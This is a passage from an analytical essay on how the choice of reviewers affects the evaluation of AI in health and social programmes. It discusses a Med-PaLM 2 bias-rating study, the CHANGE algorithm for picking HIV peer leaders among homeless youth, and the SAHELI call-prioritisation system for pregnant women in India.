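Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a team that includes all six solvers, and such a team always finds the best solution, x*. Keeping the fifty best results from 10,000 rolls almost certainly produces fifty copies of the same solver. The first team wins, but nobody hiring staff or appointing a panel can choose fifty copies of one applicant. Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median random team, which suggests to her that randomness explained the random teams' success.

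*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's criticisms of the Hong-Page theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, but accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson's criticisms and revises the assumptions to prove a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, take what seems the most sensible position. They accept the proof but consider it a weak result about what is possible with very large numbers, which can't be used to decide who should be on a real team. When they repeated the simulation, nearly half of the random teams had all twelve jump lengths between them, so they could try everything. Expertise also could not help much, because the values on the ring followed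 no pattern. They then added a rising staircase of values that a skilled solver could climb. Small teams of the best solvers now did better on simpler problems, while random teams had a slight advantage when the teams were larger and the problems more complex.

Results with people are mixed too. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when people guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

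The diversity assumption is the most worrying one for a health programme. Under this assumption, whenever the search is stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the population can find a better one. A programme can't rely on this, because it doesn't know whether anybody on its panel can see a given harm. For example, two doctors and a mother may all fail to notice that the company sending the messages is selling the women's phone numbers.

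Hong and Page warn against equating differences in how people solve problems with differences in race, sex or background. The two may go together, but groups whose members have different backgrounds also often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust. A pregnant nurse from the capital may belong to the target population and still overlook the same harms as the clinicians. To miss fewer harms, the panel in the worked example needs someone who knows what it is like to share a phone.

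### Three groups rate the same medical answers

A better test is to give different groups the same AI output and compare their objections. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024), Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues did this with Med-PaLM 2, a language model Google had adapted for medical questions. The model is now several generations old, but the study is still useful because it was mainly about the reviewers.

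The researchers, most of them at Google, recruited 11 physicians, nine specialists in health equity (avoidable and unfair differences in health between groups) and 262 members of the American public without training in either field. Five of the nine specialists also had medical training. Raters had to say whether an answer contained bias related to any aspect of identity, such as race, income, age or location, and if so of what kind. The form listed six kinds:

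- information that is wrong for some groups
- leaving some groups' experiences out
- stereotypes
- ignoring causes outside a person's control, such as poor access to clinics
- failing to challenge a prejudiced question
- withholding information or resources from some groups

All three groups rated answers to 240 questions, of which 140 were ordinary medical questions and 100 came from a collection written to provoke biased answers. The study's preprint, *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), includes the counts for the 238 questions that every group saw.

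| Raters | Share of ratings that reported bias | Answers that a majority vote marked as biased |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 4 |
| Health equity specialists | 22% | 19 |
| Lay raters | 43% | 50 |

On these questions, the results depended heavily on who the reviewers were and how many of them had to report bias for an answer to be marked as biased. The rates of marked answers and the gaps between groups were larger when one report was enough than when the rule required a majority.

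The same ranking did not hold across the study's seven new sets of challenging questions, which lay raters did not assess. Physicians reported bias in 14% of answers and equity specialists in 13%, a difference well within the margin of error. The specialists more often objected that answers to questions about American health inequalities were inaccurate for some groups or left them out. Physicians found more bias than the specialists did in answers to questions that Med-PaLM 2 had helped to write. In another task, raters compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to ordinary questions with its predecessor's. Physicians saw no difference in bias in 96% of the pairs, but the specialists saw one in about a fifth, and nearly always thought the newer model less biased.

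Lay raters also differed greatly among themselves. Those aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 and over. Black participants reported it more often than White participants, while men and women hardly differed. A panel with one seat for "the public" could therefore give it to someone who reports bias in most answers or to someone who reports it in few.

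The wording of the form may matter as much as the choice of reviewers. Earlier evaluations of Med-PaLM 2 asked physicians a single question about demographic bias and reported much less bias. Pfohl and colleagues wrote their six categories with a panel of nine equity experts, and added the one about prejudiced questions after examining the model's failures. Reviewers who are given a list of possible harms have less need to think of them on their own. But the researchers caution that the form had no place to report a generally poor answer, so raters may have called such answers biased instead.

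### Reporting more bias and finding more of it

It is tempting to conclude that lay raters found five times as much bias as physicians. They reported that much more, but some of the reports may have been wrong. The share of ratings that report bias, R, depends on three unknown quantities:

R = hs + (1 − h)f

Here h is the share of answers that are biased, s is the share of biased answers that a rater flags, and f is the share of unbiased answers that the rater flags by mistake. For the lay raters, R is 0.43. This would result if 10% of the answers were biased and lay raters flagged 70% of those and 40% of the rest, in which case most of their flags were false alarms. It would also result if half the answers were biased and lay raters flagged 80% of those and 6% of the rest, in which case nearly all their flags were right and the physicians missed most of the bias.

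Raters within each group agreed little on which answers were biased. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.02 for lay raters, 0.09 for physicians and 0.12 for equity specialists. Physicians did agree on most individual ratings, but only because they nearly always chose "no bias". Which answer lay raters happened to see made little difference to whether they reported bias. If they had flagged 80% of the biased answers and 6% of the others, they would mostly have picked the same ones, and their alpha would have been above 0.5.

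This counts against the flattering view of the lay raters, but it doesn't prove they were wrong. Nearly every answer may have contained some bias, and each person could see only the part that affected people like them. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that lay raters may have brought a wider range of perspectives and also reported bias out of caution when unsure, but say more work is needed to establish this. They had no independent record of which answers were biased.

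They did have something close to one for nine questions, which Omiye and colleagues had used earlier to test language models for false beliefs about race in medicine. Med-PaLM 2's answer to one of these questions repeated the false belief that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness. Five physicians and five equity specialists rated this answer, and only one person in each group flagged it. A rule that required only one flag would have caught the error with either group, but a majority rule would have missed it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended kidney-function formulas with an adjustment for race, although newer recommended formulas don't adjust for race.

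The fairness specialists showed little sign of doing better than the physicians on the few errors known to be real. Nine questions are far too few to settle this, and lay people did not rate them as a separate set. Haste or tiredness may explain some of the misses, since physicians typically spent about a minute on each item and one rater in that group rated 3,006 items.

Most of the raters were also far from low-resource settings. The physicians and specialists lived in the United States, Britain and India, and the lay raters were all American. One question set covered tropical diseases, but Pfohl and colleagues accept that judging bias outside Western countries requires raters who know those places. A Ghanaian mother might well object to something none of these raters would notice, or see no problem with an answer that offended them.

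Later work at Google builds on the toolbox. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that combines multiple-choice tests, automatic marking by a second AI system and human review. It cites the toolbox in recommending that test questions be written with both experts and the public, but relies mainly on clinicians and other specialists for the final human review. The framework covers whether ordinary people can understand and use an answer, but leaves for later a closer study of what a particular person could do with it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also note that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30% to 40% or more. If this is typical, some of what looks like a difference between groups may be ordinary variation between people.

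### Parents, midwives and doulas discuss an information tool

Ratings show how often people object but give little information about why. In *Where is this coming from?*, Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026) asked people for their reasons. They held four online discussions with 24 people living within 100 miles of a large hospital in Michigan. One group had eight health workers, mostly doulas (who support women through pregnancy and birth) and community health workers. Another had five clinicians, including midwives and nurses. The other 11 people were pregnant or had given birth in the past three years, and they met in two groups, one with a background in health and one without.

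Everyone saw the same illustration of an AI tool that would match a question about pregnancy to documents that clinicians had checked. If it found nothing suitable, it would say so and offer to forward the question to the person's own clinician.

One of the birthing participants feared that a question might flag her as doing something "problematic or illegal", and that her doctor would use it against her. A panel of doctors could have approved every document and still overlooked this fear. Some participants feared that certain questions could lead to a report to child protective services. Someone who needs advice on drug use in pregnancy may benefit most from a private answer, but she may also risk the most if it isn't private. If she is afraid to ask, the tool fails to help her even though it hasn't given a wrong answer.

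Another participant asked whether the tool would take account of the different treatment that Black and Brown patients receive, and worried about what would happen when it contradicted a doctor whose knowledge was out of date. A clinician wanted to know who would keep the information current after the launch, and another insisted that the tool should supplement the hospital's existing message system, not replace it. Health workers talked about helping people decide what to do next. One described a set of prompts called BRAIN, which asks a woman to consider benefits, risks, alternatives, her intuition and the option of doing nothing.

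These concerns seem to come from what each person deals with. Someone who has answered patients' messages after a long shift will think about workload, and a mother who has felt judged at the clinic will think about who reads her questions. All the groups wanted to know who had checked an answer, when, and what would happen if it was wrong.

The quotations don't establish what each group can and can't see, because Balloli and colleagues organised their findings by theme and didn't count how many people in each group raised each point. No clinician is quoted on child protective services, but some may have thought of it. Some of the professionals also drew on their own experience of giving birth. There was only one group of five clinicians, so a single talkative person could have changed which harms it discussed. Because the groups met separately, the study can't show whether a clinician would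 have taken seriously the fear of being reported once she heard it.

The study also could not establish which harms were real, because the participants were reacting to an illustration. Still, some of their objections are easy to check. A hospital can find out who would see a woman's questions, how long the system would keep them, and whether staff would have a legal duty to report any of them. Even if nobody outside the system can see the questions, the fear that someone might is still worth knowing about, because it may stop people from using the tool until someone convincingly explains that this can't happen.

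### When the public worries less than the experts

The public was the most critical group in the toolbox study, but the opposite happened in *Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025), a study across Africa. The researchers interviewed 50 experts, including doctors, AI researchers and people working in public health and digital health, for up to two hours each. They also surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa.

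Roughly three-quarters of the public said they were likely to trust a health intervention that used AI, and 98% saw benefits for people in their country. But 89% had some concern, and 47% were at least moderately concerned. Only a third would still use a tool that had proved less accurate for one group of people. The experts spoke much more about mistrust, ethical problems and obstacles in the health system. Asiedu and colleagues conclude that the public does not necessarily share experts' views on fairness, on the colonial aspects of data collection or on AI tools from abroad.

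Part of the gap may come from the method. A long interview about bias and colonial history gives an expert much more time to think of problems than a half-hour survey with set answers gives a respondent. The survey also left out many of the people a programme in a low-resource setting would serve. It was online, in English, and open only to people with a high-school education, very good reading skills and some familiarity with AI. More than half of the respondents had a bachelor's degree. A woman who has never heard of AI, or who received a cheerful automated call about her baby after the baby died, might answer quite differently.

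Even so, the result is a reason not to add lay people to a panel simply to catch more harms. In some places they may be more trusting than the professionals and would then flag fewer harms. That trust can also be correct. If experts oppose a useful tool because of its foreign origin and patients would rather have it than nothing, the patients may be noticing the harm of going without, which the experts overlook. *Nteasee* can't show which group is right, because neither judged a working system with known effects.

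### Testing reviewers on known harms

The best way to tell a reviewer who notices real harms from one who objects to everything is to include cases where the answer is already known. Of these three studies, only the toolbox study did anything like this, with its nine questions about race. Before choosing its panel, a programme could do this more thoroughly by mixing past recommendations that caused harm with others that caused none, and having clinicians, staff and programme members judge them separately before any discussion. The results would replace the worked example's invented figures with measured ones for how many harms of each kind each group misses and how many harmless recommendations it flags. The programme could then see whether a mixed panel would help and how many flags should stop a message.

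The difficulty is deciding which cases count as harmful. If clinicians alone decide, they may record a message that exposed a pregnancy as harmless because nothing in the medical record went wrong. The programme member who flags it would then appear to have raised a false alarm, and she would look like a poor reviewer in the test even though the panel needs her to notice such harms. A silent run wouldn't reveal the harm either, because the women never receive the messages. Someone whom the women can answer honestly has to ask those who did receive messages what happened next, in private and preferably not over the shared phone.

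## Choosing peer leaders for HIV prevention among homeless youth

In the studies described so far, people judged AI advice that nobody was about to act on, but a project in Los Angeles put AI advice into practice. An algorithm called CHANGE picked which homeless young people to train as peer leaders, who then talked to their friends about condoms and HIV tests. The technology is dated, since the trial ran from 2016 to 2018 and CHANGE is a planning procedure with no language model. The trial is still useful here because the researchers followed up with the young people and reported what changed.

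Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*, cite estimates that between 3% and 11.5% of homeless young people in the United States have HIV. Many of them distrust adults, which is one reason to spread HIV prevention messages through their friends. Drop-in centres, which offer food, clothing and help with services, can afford to train only a few young people as peer leaders. The standard approach is to train the most popular ones, but Yadav, Wilder and colleagues (2017), in *Influence Maximization in the Field*, point out that this tends to pick people from one part of the social network and ignore the rest.

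### How CHANGE chooses

Mapping every friendship would mean interviewing more than a hundred young people, which takes a dedicated research team days. *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2018) describes CHANGE, which is designed to work with part of the map. A worker asks a randomly chosen young person who their friends at the centre are, then interviews one of those friends, also chosen at random. The worker repeats this until they have interviewed about a fifth of the group. The second interview in each pair tends to reach a better-connected person than the first, because someone with more friends can be named by more people.

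Next, CHANGE estimates how many people would hear a message that starts with any given set of peer leaders. In the basic model, a young person who has heard the message passes it to each friend with probability p. If two of Dana's friends have heard it and each has one chance to tell her, she hears it with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.75 if p is 0.5 but only 0.19 if p is 0.1. The expected spread of a set S of peer leaders, written f(S), is the average number of people who hear the message.

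Nobody knows the true value of p. A set of leaders that is ideal for a talkative group may be a poor choice for one that rarely discusses HIV. CHANGE therefore looks for a set that does nearly as well as possible across the whole range of p, from 0 to 1. Wilder and colleagues report that their method achieved about 90% of the maximum spread whatever the value of p, and ran in minutes on a laptop.

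CHANGE chooses peer leaders one at a time, adding whoever would most increase the expected spread given those already chosen. Suppose a centre can train two people and every friend of a peer leader hears the message. Ana has eight friends. Ben has seven, but six of them are also Ana's. Cruz has four, none of whom know Ana. Choosing by popularity gives Ana and Ben, who have nine different friends between them. CHANGE would choose Ana and Cruz, who have twelve.

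Many invitees don't turn up, for example because they've been arrested or can't afford the bus. Based on pilot studies, CHANGE assumes that each invitee has a 50% chance of attending. It picks a small group for the first training session, then uses the attendance to pick the next group. If Cruz misses the first session, someone else from his part of the network becomes more valuable in the second.

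Picking leaders one at a time doesn't always produce the best plan, but Wilder and colleagues prove that the resulting plan's expected spread is at least (e − 1)/(2e − 1), or about 39%, of the best possible plan's. The proof assumes that the friendship map is right and that messages spread as the model describes, which only a field test can check. In a pilot with 64 young people, the team interviewed 18% of the network, and the chosen leaders reached 80% of the youth, about as many as two earlier algorithms had reached using the whole network.

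### Results of the trial

*A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth* (Rice, Wilder and colleagues, 2021) reports the main trial, which enrolled 713 people aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centres. Each centre went through three arms, at least six months apart so that new people could replace the earlier participants. In one arm CHANGE picked the peer leaders (253 participants), in another the researchers picked the people with the most friends (209), and in the third there were no peer leaders (251). In each of the first two arms, peer leaders made up 20% of their networks and had four hours of training, followed by seven weekly half-hour check-ins.

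| Reported behaviour | Arm | Start | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom, past month | CHANGE | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| | Most popular | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| | No peer leaders | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Vaginal sex without a condom, past month | CHANGE | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| | Most popular | 42% | 43% | 32% |
| | No peer leaders | 46% | 35% | 40% |
| HIV test, past six months | CHANGE | 74% | 82% | 75% |
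| | Most popular | 67% | 80% | 74% |
| | No peer leaders | 72% | 81% | 83% |

After adjustment for differences between the arms, the odds of anal sex without a condom fell significantly, by 33%, in the CHANGE arm compared with the arm that had no peer leaders (odds ratio 0.67, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.95). The change in the popularity arm was not significant (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.15).

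The two estimates are close and their intervals mostly overlap, so they don't prove that CHANGE worked and popularity failed. By three months, the unadjusted share had fallen by nine percentage points in both arms. The better evidence for CHANGE is that the improvement came sooner. When the researchers compared the two arms directly at one month, the odds had fallen significantly further in the CHANGE arm (odds ratio 0.43, interval 0.19 to 0.97). They made this comparison after the main analysis, and the interval only just excludes no difference. Speed matters here because many young people leave a centre within three months.

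The evidence of benefit is weaker for the other outcomes. The fall in vaginal sex without a condom was not statistically significant in the main analysis. HIV testing rose at first in every arm, and by three months it was highest in the arm without peer leaders. Rice and colleagues suggest that being surveyed about tests may prompt people to take one. Peer leaders became more likely to get tested and learned more about HIV, but there was no sign that CHANGE spread either benefit to their friends.

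The main result also calls for caution. The trial wasn't randomised, and with only three networks in each arm, one unusual group of friends could shift the figures. The arms differed from the start in sex, sexual orientation and housing. The first 54 people in the popularity arm answered a differently worded question about condoms. Only 472 participants completed the one-month survey and 415 the three-month one, and dropout was higher in the popularity arm. CHANGE looks like a promising way to pick peer leaders, and perhaps a faster one than popularity, but the trial can't establish how much better it is.

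### The decisions open to young people

Social work researchers helped to choose the problem. Peer-led HIV programmes had sometimes failed, and one suspected cause was the choice of peers, which computer scientists could treat as an optimisation problem. Social workers and social work students also ran the training. The 2021 report says the intervention's design drew partly on "community collaborations", but it doesn't name the collaborators or describe what they decided. For one earlier algorithm, service providers had suggested values for the probability that a message would pass between friends. CHANGE treats this probability as unknown, which makes the algorithm easier to use but removes one way for practitioners' knowledge to enter the calculation.

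Young people carried out most of the intervention themselves. They decided how to raise HIV with a friend, and in the check-ins they worked on what to do when a conversation went badly. Rice and colleagues also list "youth input" among the influences on the intervention's design, along with earlier research and the team's own experience, but they don't explain what the young people were asked or what changed as a result. Neither of the team's two trial reports describes young people having any influence on the algorithm, such as helping to set its goal, choose which data to collect or decide the selection rule.

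Each young person could still refuse to become a peer leader, which made them, in Baum and Laux's terms, a gate for their own recruitment. But a refusal only passed the invitation to someone else. If a young man stayed away because he thought the programme should help people find beds instead of preventing HIV, CHANGE would recommend another person.

It is also hard to tell whether young people who miss a session chose not to come or were unable to. In an early pilot, an algorithm selected 24 young people. Staff reached 16, of whom 11 took part and one declined. The 2021 report lists mistrust of research teams among the possible reasons for missing a session, along with transport and scheduling. Someone who stays away out of mistrust has made a judgement about the programme, but CHANGE treats that absence the same as one caused by a missed bus. A worker would have to ask the people who didn't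 come, and their answers would need to reach someone who could change the programme.

### From Facebook to face-to-face interviews

In the early pilot, the researchers corrected their plans through contact with young people. In *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*, Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016) built a Facebook app to record which participants were friends, because they wanted to avoid the cost of interviewing everyone. Participants needed a Facebook profile, and five of the 62 had to create one.

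The team approached 71 people, and nine declined to take part, mostly because they didn't want to share Facebook information. The Facebook data also didn't reliably show who was in contact, because some Facebook friends no longer spoke and some people who spoke every day weren't linked. The team had to add its own observations of who spent time together at the centre.

By the main trial, the team had stopped using Facebook. Interviewers instead asked each participant, "Who are your friends at this agency?", and wrote down up to ten names. The 2021 report gives accuracy as the reason for the interviews, because the relevant network is the one in which people meet face to face. The young people who refused had objected on privacy grounds. Nobody had invited them to review the data plan, and they could object only by leaving the study, but they had noticed a problem that computer scientists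 could easily have missed in the laboratory. A short conversation with a few of them before anyone wrote the app might have revealed both problems with less effort.

### People whom others name

Asking for names in person solved the Facebook problem but left another privacy problem, because participants who list their friends give the researchers information about those friends. The trial took sensible precautions. Research assistants checked whether each named person had also enrolled, and the team discarded the names of those who hadn't. Staff also told participants that their lists would feed the algorithm that picked peer leaders.

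Still, someone has to read a name before discarding it. Agreeing to answer a survey also isn't quite the same as agreeing to let other people report one's friendships. Ben might have joined for the survey and deliberately left Ana off his own list, perhaps because he owes her money or doesn't want a former partner to know they talk. The reports don't describe any way for him to remove the link.

The sampling method makes this harder. In the trial, the researchers interviewed every participant about their friends, but CHANGE is meant to let an ordinary centre interview only a fifth of its young people. This improves privacy because fewer people have to answer personal questions, but most of the people on the map would then be there because somebody else named them, without being asked themselves. A centre that uses CHANGE as a routine service may also have no research ethics committee to insist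 on discarding names.

A friendship map can be especially dangerous for this group. A violent ex-partner could use it to find someone who is hiding, and the police could use it to find a suspect's friends. Neither report mentions a leak, but the outcomes they measure are condom use, testing and knowledge, so the results wouldn't show a quarrel over who named whom. A centre could reduce the risk by announcing in advance that it will ask for names, letting anyone opt out of being named, and destroying the map after training. Young people who use the centre are well placed to say whether these steps would be enough, and which links they would never want written down.

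### Young people with few friends

CHANGE aims to maximise the number of people who hear the message. In the invented example, Eli has no friends at the centre, so training him would add only him to that number, and he would get a place only after everyone who would add more. He is also the person least likely to hear the message from a peer leader. Choosing by popularity would treat him no better and would miss the smaller circles that CHANGE reaches, but neither method gives extra weight to people who are left out.

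The choice of peer leaders matters more because the role also benefited them. They received $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in, up to $200 in all, and they had the clearest gains in testing and knowledge. The selection therefore also decided who got these benefits, and it favoured youth who already had friends. Similar worries arise wherever a programme ranks people by expected benefit.

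In the programme's defence, a peer leader with no connections to other young people can't spread a message, and everyone at the centres could still get condoms and weekly HIV tests on site. If places are scarce and the aim is to prevent infections, giving one to Eli may mean that several other people hear nothing. A centre could instead send an outreach worker to talk to him, or reserve one training place in ten for young people whom nobody names. Either would use some of the centre's resources, and the algorithm can estimate how much less the message would spread if a place were reserved. Whether to accept that loss is a question of values, and there is no technical reason why young people at the centre couldn't help answer it.

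The trial can't show how much isolated people lost, because its results leave out many of those with the weakest ties to the centre. People who missed both follow-up surveys tended to have visited the centre less often and over a shorter period.

### Officials judge newer systems

More recent HIV work with homeless youth relies less on friendship maps. For example, in *HIV and Substance Use Reduction for Youth Experiencing Homelessness*, Santa Maria, Businelle and colleagues (2026) developed tailored messages for a phone app that adapts its support to the user. Researchers have also started to ask more carefully what people think of AI that allocates help, though they often ask officials.

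Rice and Onasch-Vera, who both worked on CHANGE, also took part in one such study, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 13 policymakers who influence how Los Angeles allocates housing. In 2024 more than 75,000 people there were homeless, and the system had 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them occupied. The researchers presented an AI system, trained on past records, that would place each person in a queue for permanent housing with support, short-term rental help or services alone. They estimated from historical data that it could help about 300 more people leave homelessness.

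The policymakers knew a good deal that was missing from the system's data. One explained that the records may list a disability and a health condition without the details, so a man with a prosthetic leg and asthma can look much like someone with schizophrenia and serious lung disease. Another said that workers record when someone gets housing but rarely find out whether the housing suited that person. Case managers sometimes inflate a client's vulnerability score to improve the client's chances of getting a home. Street outreach reaches Hispanic people less often than their share of the homeless population, so an algorithm trained on its records would reproduce the gap. Nearly all the policymakers wanted a person to stay involved, but one warned that busy staff may treat a suggestion as a rule. The projected gain of 300 people assumes that staff follow the AI's recommendations every time,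 so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain after human review.

The policymakers disagreed about fairness. One version of the system gave each racial group the same rate of permanent housing, and another gave each group the same rate of leaving homelessness. One policymaker distrusted the second version because past discrimination might distort the predictions, and another objected to the first because not everyone needs permanent housing.

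The interviewees were also divided about telling people their place in the queue. One feared that people would stop engaging with the government if they learned the wait was ten years. Another was uneasy about disclosure but admitted that, if homeless, they would want to know. The choice of interviewees matters most here, because officials have to deal with the disappointment an honest answer causes, while the person waiting has to decide whether to move in with a relative or stay near the case worker. Only two of the 13 had ever been homeless. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more input from current and former clients, whom some earlier studies of similar tools had included.

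Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) studied a more developed tool in Pennsylvania. For *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, they showed 11 staff from three county health departments a map of predicted overdose risk. The model used state records of controlled-drug prescriptions to estimate each patient's risk of a fatal opioid overdose within six months. It scored 0.861 on a standard measure of accuracy, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who died had an 86% chance of having a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't.

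The officials liked the map but saw that its data covered only people with prescriptions, a problem this figure doesn't measure. People who buy illegal fentanyl and never see a doctor aren't in the database, and one official thought they were at greater risk. Another said that "people aren't dying for the same reason" as five or ten years earlier, when prescription opioids played a larger part. If most of the people now dying aren't in the database, a model can rank the patients in it well and still lead a health department to send its outreach team to the wrong neighbourhood.

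The developers needed this kind of local knowledge, but it came late. They had built the model to help doctors prescribe, and they consulted the departments only once they had a prototype. Sivaraman and colleagues reasonably explain that local officials are overworked and hard to recruit without something to show them. They also accept that involving officials earlier would have made it possible to explore more fully what the tool could be. Once the prototype existed, officials could still ask for different data, but providing it would have required a largely new model.

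The participants were public health experts, medical staff, administrators and finance staff. Sivaraman and colleagues report no sessions with people who use drugs or their families. One department wanted to add police information to the map to get a fuller picture of the local drug market. People who use drugs might see that combination very differently, because many states originally set up their prescription databases to help investigate drug offences. Some people may not call for help after an overdose if they come to believe the call will put their street on a map that the police can see.

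## Choosing which mothers to telephone in India

CHANGE picked peer leaders at three drop-in centres. In India, a system called SAHELI similarly chose, every week, which women a health worker should telephone. The women had signed up for a programme that sent recorded health messages to hundreds of thousands of pregnant women and new mothers. Many gradually stopped listening, and the calls were meant to encourage them to start again.

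ARMMAN, a charity in Mumbai, runs the programme, which is called mMitra. It phones each woman every week with a free message of a minute or two, suited to her stage of pregnancy, continuing until her child is one. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. An earlier trial linked the messages to better infant care, but around 22% of women drop out within three months. A health worker who phones can ask why a woman has stopped listening and perhaps move the messages to a better time of day, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, report that 20,000 women were enrolling each month and that ARMMAN could make 1,000 calls a week, enough for roughly one in five of them.

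Researchers at Google built SAHELI (Hindi for "female friend") with ARMMAN's staff. The system produces a list of mothers for people to call.

### Ranking mothers by how much a call would help

SAHELI uses a restless multi-armed bandit model, which the mathematician Peter Whittle introduced in 1988. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. ARMMAN can call only some mothers and has to choose which, much as a gambler with a few coins has to choose which machines to play. The model is called "restless" because a mother's listening can change from week to week even if nobody calls her.

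The model classes each mother's state each week as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" if she didn't. Her state next week depends on her state this week and on whether a health worker calls. The model therefore needs four probabilities for each mother: her chances of engaging next week from either state, with and without a call.

Suppose that three mothers have stopped listening and a health worker has time to call one of them. The numbers are invented.

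| Mother | Chance of listening next week without a call | Chance with a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

If the health worker calls nobody, the expected number of listeners next week is 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.65. Calling A raises it to 0.75, calling B to 0.95 and calling C to 0.68. So B gets the call, and A would be next. C, the least engaged of the three, comes last, although a programme that phoned whoever was most likely to drop out would start with her.

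SAHELI also accounts for weeks after the next one. It aims to maximise the total number of weeks in which mothers listen, giving later weeks less weight, with at most k calls a week. Computing the best plan for thousands of mothers is intractable, so SAHELI uses Whittle's shortcut, which gives each mother a score. If ARMMAN received a bonus, λ, for each week it didn't call a mother, her score, the Whittle index, would be the smallest λ that made not calling her as good as calling her. If only next week counted, B's index would solve λ + 0.10 = 0.40, which gives 0.30, the same as her gain in the table. ARMMAN calls the k mothers with the highest scores.

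Over a longer period, it matters whether a mother keeps listening once she has started. Suppose B has only a 30% chance of listening again the week after she listens. A fourth mother, D, gains less from a call (her chance rises from 0.10 to 0.30), but once she is listening she has a 90% chance of carrying on. Let g be the gain from one call, q the chance that a mother resumes listening without a call, and r the chance that a listening mother continues without one. If nobody calls her again, the call adds on average

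g / (1 − (r − q))

weeks of listening in the long run. For B this is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.4 weeks. For D it is 0.20 / 0.20, or one week, so D should get the call. Mate, Madaan and colleagues, in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, ran simulations in which a rule that looked only one week ahead sometimes did worse than picking mothers at random.

The probabilities are hard to estimate for a woman who has just enrolled, because she has no listening history and the estimates have to come from other women. The deployed system sorted past participants into 20 groups according to how their listening changed when nobody called. It then assigned each new woman to a group using her registration details, such as age, schooling, income, language and stage of pregnancy. Women in the same group and the same state got the same score, so there were only 40 possible scores.

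B's score would therefore describe women whose forms resemble hers, and B might be quite different. When Verma and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with women's own records, the average error was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this error must be noise, because a few weeks of call logs give only a rough idea of one person's habits. Poor predictions about individuals can still produce a list that raises listening overall, but they are weak evidence that a particular woman wouldn't benefit from a call.

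### Effects on listening

In 2021, Mate and colleagues tested an early version of the model with 23,003 women in three groups. For seven weeks, health workers followed the model's ranking to call an average of 225 women a week from one group. They called the same number from a second group in rotation, starting with those who had enrolled first. They made no such calls to the third group, although any woman could still request one. The callers did not know which group each woman was in.

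The trial counted "engagement drops" by comparing each week's listening with the level at the start and adding up the losses, so a woman who stopped listening for four weeks counted four times. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. Calls to women chosen by the model prevented 622 drops, a reduction of 32% (p = 0.044, where p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the calls had no effect). Calls made in rotation prevented 101, or 5%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.740). The group with AI-chosen calls had 28% fewer drops than the rotation group (p = 0.098).

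Researchers usually call a result significant only if p is below 0.05, but Mate and colleagues used a looser limit of 0.1 for the comparison with rotation. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that AI-chosen calls are better than no calls, and weaker evidence that they are better than calling women in rotation. The benefit was also modest in absolute terms, at about four extra weeks of listening for every ten calls, though some women may have kept listening after the trial ended.

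ARMMAN put SAHELI into regular use in April 2022. Verma and colleagues followed 5,000 women for 12 weeks, alongside a similar group that ARMMAN did not call, and found 30.5% fewer drops in the SAHELI group. That group listened to 60,000 more seconds of messages in total, or 12 seconds per woman over three months. Most of the women in such a group would not have received a call, so those who did probably gained more than this average. The comparison was again with no calls, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

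The ranking's advantage seems to have varied. Early results from two updated models in 2022 showed a smaller difference from rotation than the first trial had. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial of 9,000 women that compared two ways of training the model. The original method predicts each woman's probabilities as accurately as it can and then ranks the women. The newer one, decision-focused learning, trains the model directly to produce lists that would have raised listening in past data. The newer method reduced drops in listening by 31% compared with no calls, while the original method reduced them by only 10%, down from 32% in 2021. This trial had no rotation group, so ARMMAN still can't be sure how much better the new model is than rotation.

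### Effects on health knowledge and behaviour

Listening is useful only if it changes what mothers know or do. Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, surveyed women after they had given birth. AI-chosen calls had increased listening by about seven seconds per message over the next 12 messages. The women who were called also scored slightly higher on questions about health and their use of the programme. This difference was not significant (p = 0.13), even though the analysis concentrated on women whose listening had improved.

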